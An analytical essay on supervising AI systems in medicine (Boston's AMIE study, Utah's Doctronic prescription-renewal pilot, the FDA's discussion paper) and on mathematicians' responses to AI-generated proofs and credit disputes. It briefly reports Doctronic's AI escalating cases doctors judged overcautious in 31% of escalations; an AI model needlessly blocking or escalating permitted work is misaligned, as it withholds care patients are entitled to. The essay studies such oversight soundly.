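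Parsons and Rodman's claim is meant to hold "however accurate" the AI becomes, so no trial of accuracy would change their minds. Their argument combines two separate ideas. One is that somebody must answer for a bad result. That need not be the doctor who saw the patient, since the law could make a hospital or a manufacturer pay. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter himself relays a doubt about the present arrangement from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, who asks whether it is fair to sue a doctor who trusted an AI after it had been right 20 times in a row.

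The essay is weakest on the other idea, that treatment should fit the particular patient, because it measures treatment by agreement with guidelines. Suppose an 85-year-old would rather accept a higher risk of a stroke than take a drug that makes her dizzy. A doctor who respects that choice may score worse than an AI that prescribes the drug, but a study that counts only guideline treatment as correct cannot show which of them served her better. An AI could also ask her what she prefers, and with unlimited time it might do so more patiently than a doctor.

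This objection concerns treatment far more than diagnosis. A clinic could let an AI diagnose without review where trials show that review does not help, and have a doctor settle the treatment with the patient. Parsons and Rodman's argument allows this division of work, but the AMA's June policy does not, because it would put every AI tool under the treating doctor's direction.

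## Medicine: granting AI systems independence by stages

Teaching hospitals give trainee doctors more independence as they prove themselves. A medical student questions patients and reports to a doctor, a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) treats them under supervision, and a fully trained doctor works alone. A clinic in Boston, the state of Utah and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have each tried or proposed something similar for AI. Starting AI systems under supervision could supply some of the evidence missing from the dispute in *JAMA*.

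### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE outperformed primary care doctors in typed consultations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, posted in March 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Google's parent company paid for the study. Each patient had booked an urgent care appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the symptoms, checked its summary with the patient and listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the conversation and a summary. It also drafted a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers used only for comparison and did not show to the patient or doctor.

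The study had a human on the loop, with one of seven internal medicine specialists watching each chat live on a shared screen. The specialists had instructions to step in if someone was in immediate danger, the chat seriously distressed the patient, they saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After each chat, they spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as 3%. They spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. The study excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. None of the participants turned out to need emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency,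 which may be the most important skill for a system that talks to patients before a doctor does.

Eight weeks later, three doctors used medical records to determine the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in about 75% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

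AMIE's lead in the simulations therefore disappeared when doctors could work in their usual way. But the comparison is hard to interpret. The doctors could examine patients and read their records, which AMIE could not. Most had also read AMIE's list, so some of their diagnoses may have come from it. The doctors' access to the list also affects AMIE's accuracy score. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. AMIE scored somewhat higher in those cases, though it also did well in the other 46.

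In interviews, five of the supervisors described AMIE as thorough and generally agreed with its view of the cases. They considered it a promising "resident-level" tool that works best under clear supervision. They worried that it might misjudge how urgent a case was, reinforce patients' health anxieties, or lead patients and doctors to rely on it too much. The clinic's doctors compared its summaries to those of a third-year medical student. These comparisons describe AMIE's typical work, but whether to let it work alone depends largely on its rare mistakes, and 100 chats are too few to reveal many of them.

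A doctor watched every chat from beginning to end, so the arrangement probably used more of doctors' time than it saved. To save time, a clinic would have to supervise less as evidence accumulated, as Utah plans to do.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

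The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. All parties had signed the agreement by late October 2025, although its title calls it a draft.

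A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine, and the system compares the label with a national prescription record. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. If it considers a renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. It refers the patient to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

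Doctors' review of the AI's decisions becomes lighter with each phase:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's AI has a human in the loop in phase one and is autonomous by phase three. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

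The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule than the signed agreement. It describes doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients across all drugs. If each patient renewed one drug, that would average little more than one patient per drug, so the AI could start renewing some drugs alone before a doctor had checked any of their renewals. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

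### Objections from doctors

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only once the system was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that otherwise patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

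The board describes how refills should be handled more than how they usually are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the memo also acknowledges that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main target, and Doctronic's system does not routinely have access to that record.

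The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. Its reasons were that the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and that doctors review every renewal in phase one. Neither is very convincing. The drug list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memo itself says kidney tests are relevant to it. The doctors' review is temporary, so it cannot justify doing without records in phase three.

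The state's advisers found specific risks. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For a blood thinner, it proposed adding questions about bleeding before each renewal and regular visits to a doctor. The office later told the board that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

### Who is liable in Utah

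Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the state offices involved. However, the state promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. The prescription can therefore name a doctor who never dealt with the patient and does not risk their licence over the decision.

Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The legal scholar Michelle Mello had already criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI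 in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state has since listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot.

### Results so far

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

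The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks. The second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask about a symptom. The state has started an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if its doctors questioned some of the patients themselves.

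An early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, but he attributed only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost, so faster renewals would remove only part of that share.

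### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments on how to regulate medical products that use generative AI. This discussion paper is not draft or final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

The paper suggests rating the risk of each function on two axes: how independently it acts and how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a range of independence from information that does not direct anyone to act, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The placements below are illustrative and not the FDA's.

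| Function | How independently it acts | Harm if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a patient's symptoms for a doctor | Informs without directing action | Usually low, but high if it leaves out chest pain |
| Treatment recommendation | Directs an action that a person takes | Low for hay fever, high for cancer |
| Automatic prescription renewal | Acts by itself | Low for an allergy tablet, high for a blood thinner |

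Doctronic's system would count as supervised action in phase one and autonomous action in phase three, even if its code stayed the same. Its position on the harm axis would depend on the drug. A regulator would therefore have to rate each use of a system separately, since a single rating for the whole product would be too strict for allergy tablets or too lax for blood thinners. Functions for patients may also need stricter controls because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

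Companies cannot yet use the axes to work out what they must prove. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not set the level of testing for each combination of independence and harm, or explain how the combinations relate to the agency's three existing risk classes for devices. The FDA's paper also does not settle which AI functions count as medical devices.

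### Examining the product and watching it afterwards

The FDA also discusses a two-stage "competency assessment", which it says was inspired by how doctors train and qualify. Before release, the maker would first benchmark the product outside patient care, much as a medical student sits an examination, and then confirm clinically that it performs as intended.

One reason for this approach is that generative AI can receive and produce too many different texts for anyone to test them all, as MedTech Dive explains. Medical examinations also test only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but they work because a person who answers the sampled questions well can usually answer similar ones. That assumption is less safe for AI, whose abilities are more uneven.

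The assessment would cover the whole finished product, including its foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company may have supplied. If that supplier later updates the model, the approved product may behave differently. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, for device makers to cite with permission. But if a supplier declines to file, or gives no notice of updates, the device maker would have to discover any change through its own tests.

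After release, riskier systems would be monitored more closely. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this, because an error that affects one patient in 5,000 is unlikely to appear in a trial of a few hundred. However, some patients would be harmed before anyone noticed the pattern. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, whereas the proposals for testing before release appear to fit existing processes. Without those powers, the FDA could relax its testing requirements and then be unable to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

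### How far an AI system resembles a trainee

Utah officials have considered treating AI much like a trainee doctor. Their slides for the medical board describe a possible licensing route in which the FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division handles continuing enforcement. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also argued for licensing AI, because medicine standardised its own training to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

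A resident who passes a year of supervised work has much the same abilities the next day, but an AI system may have been changed. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but the 100 chats were in effect 50 with each version. The upper limit on the rate of safety stops is therefore about 6% for either version alone, compared with 3% for all 100 chats together.

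Doctronic likewise says it can "tune" its system to approve more renewals now that doctors have found many escalations overcautious. That could help patients, but a system that escalates less will probably also miss some cases that a doctor should see. Doctors have so far reviewed only the more cautious version. The agreement provides for continuous improvement but does not require reviews to start again after a major change. Mello calls a related danger "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after adoption without the original level of scrutiny.

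Using many copies of the same AI model makes its errors more dangerous but also easier to correct. A resident who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers only their own patients, while a flaw in a model can affect all its users on the same day. But reviewers can combine evidence from every copy of a version, and a single correction can reach all of them faster than a hospital could retrain its residents.

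Supervisors also rely on residents to ask for help when a case is beyond their ability. Escalation serves the same purpose in Utah, but it works only if the system can detect when a case is too hard for it. AMIE's confidence rose as its chats went on but did not predict whether it was right. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors' confidence is a poor guide too. This is a reason to base escalation on facts that someone can check, such as the drug or a missing blood test, and not on the AI's confidence alone.

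The biggest difference is that a doctor can lose their licence and career, while a penalty can influence a model only by influencing its maker. Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which gives Doctronic a strong motive to avoid harm during the pilot. That motive would be weaker if the company could limit what it owes injured patients to $200. The doctor named on the prescription has little reason to make up for a weaker motive, since the state has promised not to discipline them for the AI's decision.

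## Mathematics: what the profession objected to

In 2026, mathematicians protested in larger numbers as AI got better, even though a computer can check many AI proofs line by line and mistakes would not injure patients, as they might in medicine. They raised five kinds of objection: AI proofs may be wrong, AI may use people's ideas without credit, companies are gaining control over which problems get attention, students may stop learning to do mathematics for themselves, and a proof that nobody understands may defeat the purpose of the subject.

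### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss the use of machines in mathematical research. A group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. According to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*, the group waited for full consensus on the text before publishing. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed it, though its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. More than 2,600 people have signed.

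The declaration begins by listing the features of mathematics it aims to preserve. A proof should give certainty and show why its conclusion is true. Named people should take credit for a result and answer for its errors. Nobody should need secret knowledge or special equipment to check an argument. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty and choose their own questions.

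The drafters see AI as a threat to all of this. It can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from right ones, and it often fails to cite the work it draws on. Companies announce results by press release before anyone can evaluate them. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. Its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later.

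Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, said in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main AI companies were using mathematics to attract investment. The companies are also interested in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, which lets them generate huge numbers of problems and train their models on the results. The drafters object that some of these models are then used for purposes, such as warfare and mass surveillance, that many mathematicians never meant to support.

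They ask researchers to disclose the automated tools they use, to take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and never to credit an AI as an author. They say professional bodies and funders should insist on peer review, support laboratories that are independent of industry, and let authors refuse to have their work used as training data. They suggest that these bodies and funders might also require a human description of the central arguments in any AI proof. They also want companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and to let employees speak openly about corporate policy.

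Journals and funders can enforce some of this, but the drafters concede that mathematicians have no recognised say in companies' decisions. The declaration also told policymakers not to "believe the hype", because companies had a commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do. That advice quickly became dated. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable used an equation short enough for a social media post to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another.

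A few days later Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. By then mathematicians worried less about companies exaggerating what AI could do than about what it could actually do.

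### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours (Torres, 2026, *No. 025*). In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated that the computing cost at least $15 million. He thought probably nobody had yet read and understood the 166-page proof.

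Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released proofs of blowup for three related systems of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They had collaborated privately and used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their proofs used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

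Tao (2026) explains that the approach starts with a solution and repeatedly adds small corrections that vary rapidly in space and occupy only a small region. The slowly varying part of the flow makes each correction grow exponentially but is almost unaffected by it. The correction becomes dominant just before the blowup, in time for the next correction to build on it. Earlier versions needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that defect.

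By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI took up the problem after hearing of the pair's progress. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, without Alpöge, and complained that Alpöge's working at Anthropic was annoying. Buckmaster also asked whether his private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had helped shape the company's proof. He said outside pressure had forced the pair to publish before their papers were fit to read.

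Mills reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI denies any connection with other research. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's account of events differs substantially from Buckmaster's, and Bubeck has published a response.

Buckmaster makes two accusations. The first is that OpenAI heard a rival was close and put 10,000 agents on the problem. Some might call that "unsportsmanlike", in Aaronson's word, but it does not make the proof anyone else's. The second, far more serious, is that OpenAI took the method from a customer's private sessions. The published accounts do not settle whether that happened. Torres reports that two mathematicians in Dresden, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, have a similar suspicion about their own conversations with ChatGPT and another of OpenAI's results.

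Everyone agrees that the approach goes back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, yet the manuscript lists only "OpenAI" as its author. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this makes it impossible to tell what came from earlier work, from the company's staff or from the AI agents. Listing only the company also leaves no named person to answer for the result, although the Leiden drafters had asked for one three months before. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, pointed out that computer checking establishes that a proof is correct but cannot by itself settle who deserves the credit.

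### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. Tao, one of the 25 medallists, regretted that they had no time for the kind of consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration.

The medallists call the companies misaligned, the word AI researchers use for a system that pursues something other than what people want from it. The goal of mathematics, they write, is "conceptual understanding and insight", and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for that. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it was a sure sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until a student could learn it from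 a textbook. A company that uses famous problems as a benchmark wants to show how capable its model is, and a finished proof is enough for that.

The medallists also fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science made the same complaint to the Korean news site iNews24 about projects that try an AI on large numbers of problems at once and solve a few. He contrasted these projects with the custom of holding back even a finished paper to develop its ideas further.

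A correct answer from an AI could do harm, most likely by removing the reason to work on the problem. A young mathematician who might have spent three years on a problem has less reason to begin once it is settled, and whatever they would have found along the way stays undiscovered. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), Gans compares this with browsing in a library, where people looking for one book used to find a better one on the same shelf. That kind of discovery died out when reading moved online. But people still read the articles they find online, whereas an AI can settle a conjecture without anyone reading the proof.

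The medallists think AI could speed up genuine understanding, and they do not reject it. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that by September Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" and saying that the situation had become markedly worse. The medallists say in their declaration that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology but, unlike the Leiden drafters, they do not say what those people should do.

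In a separate letter that month, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians are well placed to give this warning because they can see how fast AI is improving without relying on AI companies' claims.

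### The Association for Human Mathematics

Some mathematicians wanted a boycott. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced itself in the same week as the medallists' declaration, although its founders had begun work before the Navier–Stokes news. It aims to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies", and its working groups are drafting policies on teaching, hiring and journals.

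Anyone in mathematical research, from graduate students upwards, can join the association for free by making the two public commitments listed on its *Members* page. Members will not work for, advise or publicise commercial AI companies, and they will not publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports and teaching materials. Those who join the "AI-free caucus" also promise not to use AI models in their research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of them in the caucus.

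A member outside the caucus may therefore ask an AI for a proof, as long as they write it up themselves. This fits the association's view that people acquire mathematical expertise through writing and careful thought, since it is hard to write out a proof properly without coming to understand it. About two thirds of members have gone further and joined the caucus. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, already works in a similar way. He told the IMA for *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he thinks about his ideas without AI, and compared this to not wanting AI to educate his children.

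The boycott is easier to keep for mathematicians with permanent posts. A doctoral student who gives up AI will probably be at a disadvantage when competing for jobs with others who use it, unless hiring committees stop counting papers. That may be why hiring is one of the association's three main topics.

### Mathematicians who disagreed

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of temperaments, from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want to understand and value problems as a means. The declaration treats understanding as the goal of the whole subject, and Gowers did not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament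 was wrong. He also feared that the profession might become bitterly divided.

Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him. According to Aaronson, he also belonged to a group that advised OpenAI on a large release of AI proofs in October. Gowers has reason to resent the new systems, because his research group had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models succeeded without any of the group's insights.

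His spectrum is a good objection to the declaration's wording, but it makes the loss look larger. A mathematician who wants to understand can still study an AI's proof, whereas one who wants to solve problems loses that goal when an AI solves them first.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, rejects the declaration more completely in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed what they count as understanding, and even as proof. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later to proofs that relied on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than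 any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood. Nguyen says they can therefore also build on a machine's proof once a computer has verified it.

The example of finite simple groups only partly supports him. Perhaps no one person understands the whole classification, but people wrote it, so at least one author understood each piece. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, there may have been no one who understood any piece of it. Nguyen replies that a "village" of mathematicians can interpret what an AI produces, and that having to choose what to interpret will make them think harder about what is worth understanding. That could well happen if enough mathematicians still want to do this work.

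He also compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once demanded great ingenuity and now takes only a satellite receiver. Nobody regrets this change, because sailors only wanted to know where they were. He and the medallists disagree about whether mathematicians, likewise, only want the answer.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames the profession. He writes that universities and journals spent decades rewarding researchers for the number of papers they produced, so it is strange to complain about machines that are extraordinarily efficient at producing them. He also thinks it is naive to be surprised that a corporation has commercial aims.

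Aaronson does not expect to ever again "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". If he proves one, it will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or instruction. He says he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Go professionals still compete although a program plays better, but their audience pays to watch people compete. Universities will need some other reason to pay people to prove theorems that a machine could prove.

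### If every AI proof were correct and properly credited

Even if companies released only correct proofs, each with full credit for the ideas it used, the number of proofs would still be a burden. Journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American, and someone would still have to decide which are worth reading.

In this imagined world, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would receive proper credit, and Buckmaster would have no reason to wonder about his private sessions. But he and Alpöge would still not have had the weeks they wanted to make their proofs readable. A company with enough computing power could overtake them, cite them correctly and still get the publicity.

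Control of the research agenda would therefore remain in dispute. The Leiden drafters fear that problems will get attention because AI can handle them rather than because experts think they are deep, and that researchers who lack the best models, or refuse to use them, will lose out on jobs and funding. These complaints are about who owns the AI, so public laboratories with their own computers, which the drafters ask for, could address many of them. However, few universities could now spend $15 million on one proof.

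The training problem would get worse, because students have some reason to distrust a proof that might be wrong but very little reason to struggle for weeks when they can get a correct one immediately. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told iNews24 that beginners need the frustration of hard exercises, and that a language model gives them one answer to a problem they might otherwise have approached in several ways.

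Gowers gives the example of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, beginning with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61), then the differences between those (12, 18 and 24), and found that the next differences are always 6. He then discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He never proved the theorem, but he later understood the standard material on polynomials much better for having played with it.

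Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so an existing solution need not stop anyone from learning. But the boy did not know about Euler's solution, and he had no machine to ask. Go players keep their skills partly because tournaments force them to play without help, and mathematics teachers may need something similar.

Students also need a reason to enter the profession. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that the students among them might be entering a profession that "might not even exist". The audience reacted angrily, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Correct proofs and proper citations would not have reassured them.

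The remaining objection is about meaning, and it involves both a public and a private loss. The public loss is that people may no longer understand the mathematics they have. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that this matters in practice because people who grasp the new ideas in a proof can use them elsewhere. He concedes that this reason is weaker for anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

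In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. This would reward the work that the medallists say is being lost and answer Doğan's complaint about incentives. The remedy may not last, though, because AI is likely to get better at explaining too, and explanations would then become as poor a sign of human understanding as proofs are now. The medallists' public goal could still be met, since people can learn from a machine's explanations, but mathematicians would have a weaker claim to be the ones who provide them.

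The private loss for mathematicians is the satisfaction of discovering something that nobody knew, which better AI can only make rarer. That loss explains some of the grief in a profession that few people enter for the money, but it doesn't justify withholding a proof from everyone else.

Tao has already ranked some new results by how well people understand them. On 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed work on its three topics from most to least "digested". The first was a proof that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu relied heavily on AI, but they wrote a proof that a person could read.

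## Mathematics: who checks, releases and takes credit for AI proofs

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians, and staff were still discussing how to tell the rest of the profession. Mathematicians had no agreed procedure for releasing proofs that nobody yet understood, and over the next two months they tried to create one.

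### An advisory group without power

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) began when OpenAI approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent body instead and invited others to join (*Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the Fields medallists' declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign it. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members accept no payment. AGMAI will advise any company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics, but it has no power over what a company decides.

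In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that nine people cannot represent a profession with such varied opinions, and that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it in publicity that the group cannot match. He joined anyway because he thought refusing would be worse. Mathematicians who will not say how to publish AI results properly are in a weak position to complain when companies do it badly, and OpenAI could have used a refusal to portray them as "out of touch luddites". The medallists' declaration had also called on companies to address its concerns, so Hairer felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to one.

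Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer, doubted that advice would help, since the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. But employees would have been less free to criticise OpenAI in public than AGMAI's members, who have signed nothing that limits their public statements except confidentiality requirements. Within days, the members published a criticism of the company's basic approach.

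### What the group asked for

AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, makes recommendations that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported, though not necessarily a majority. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the group fears a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else.

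For companies that carry on anyway, the advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, and help fund efforts to understand it. AGMAI wants existing non-profits to distribute that money, so that companies do not direct the study of their own results.

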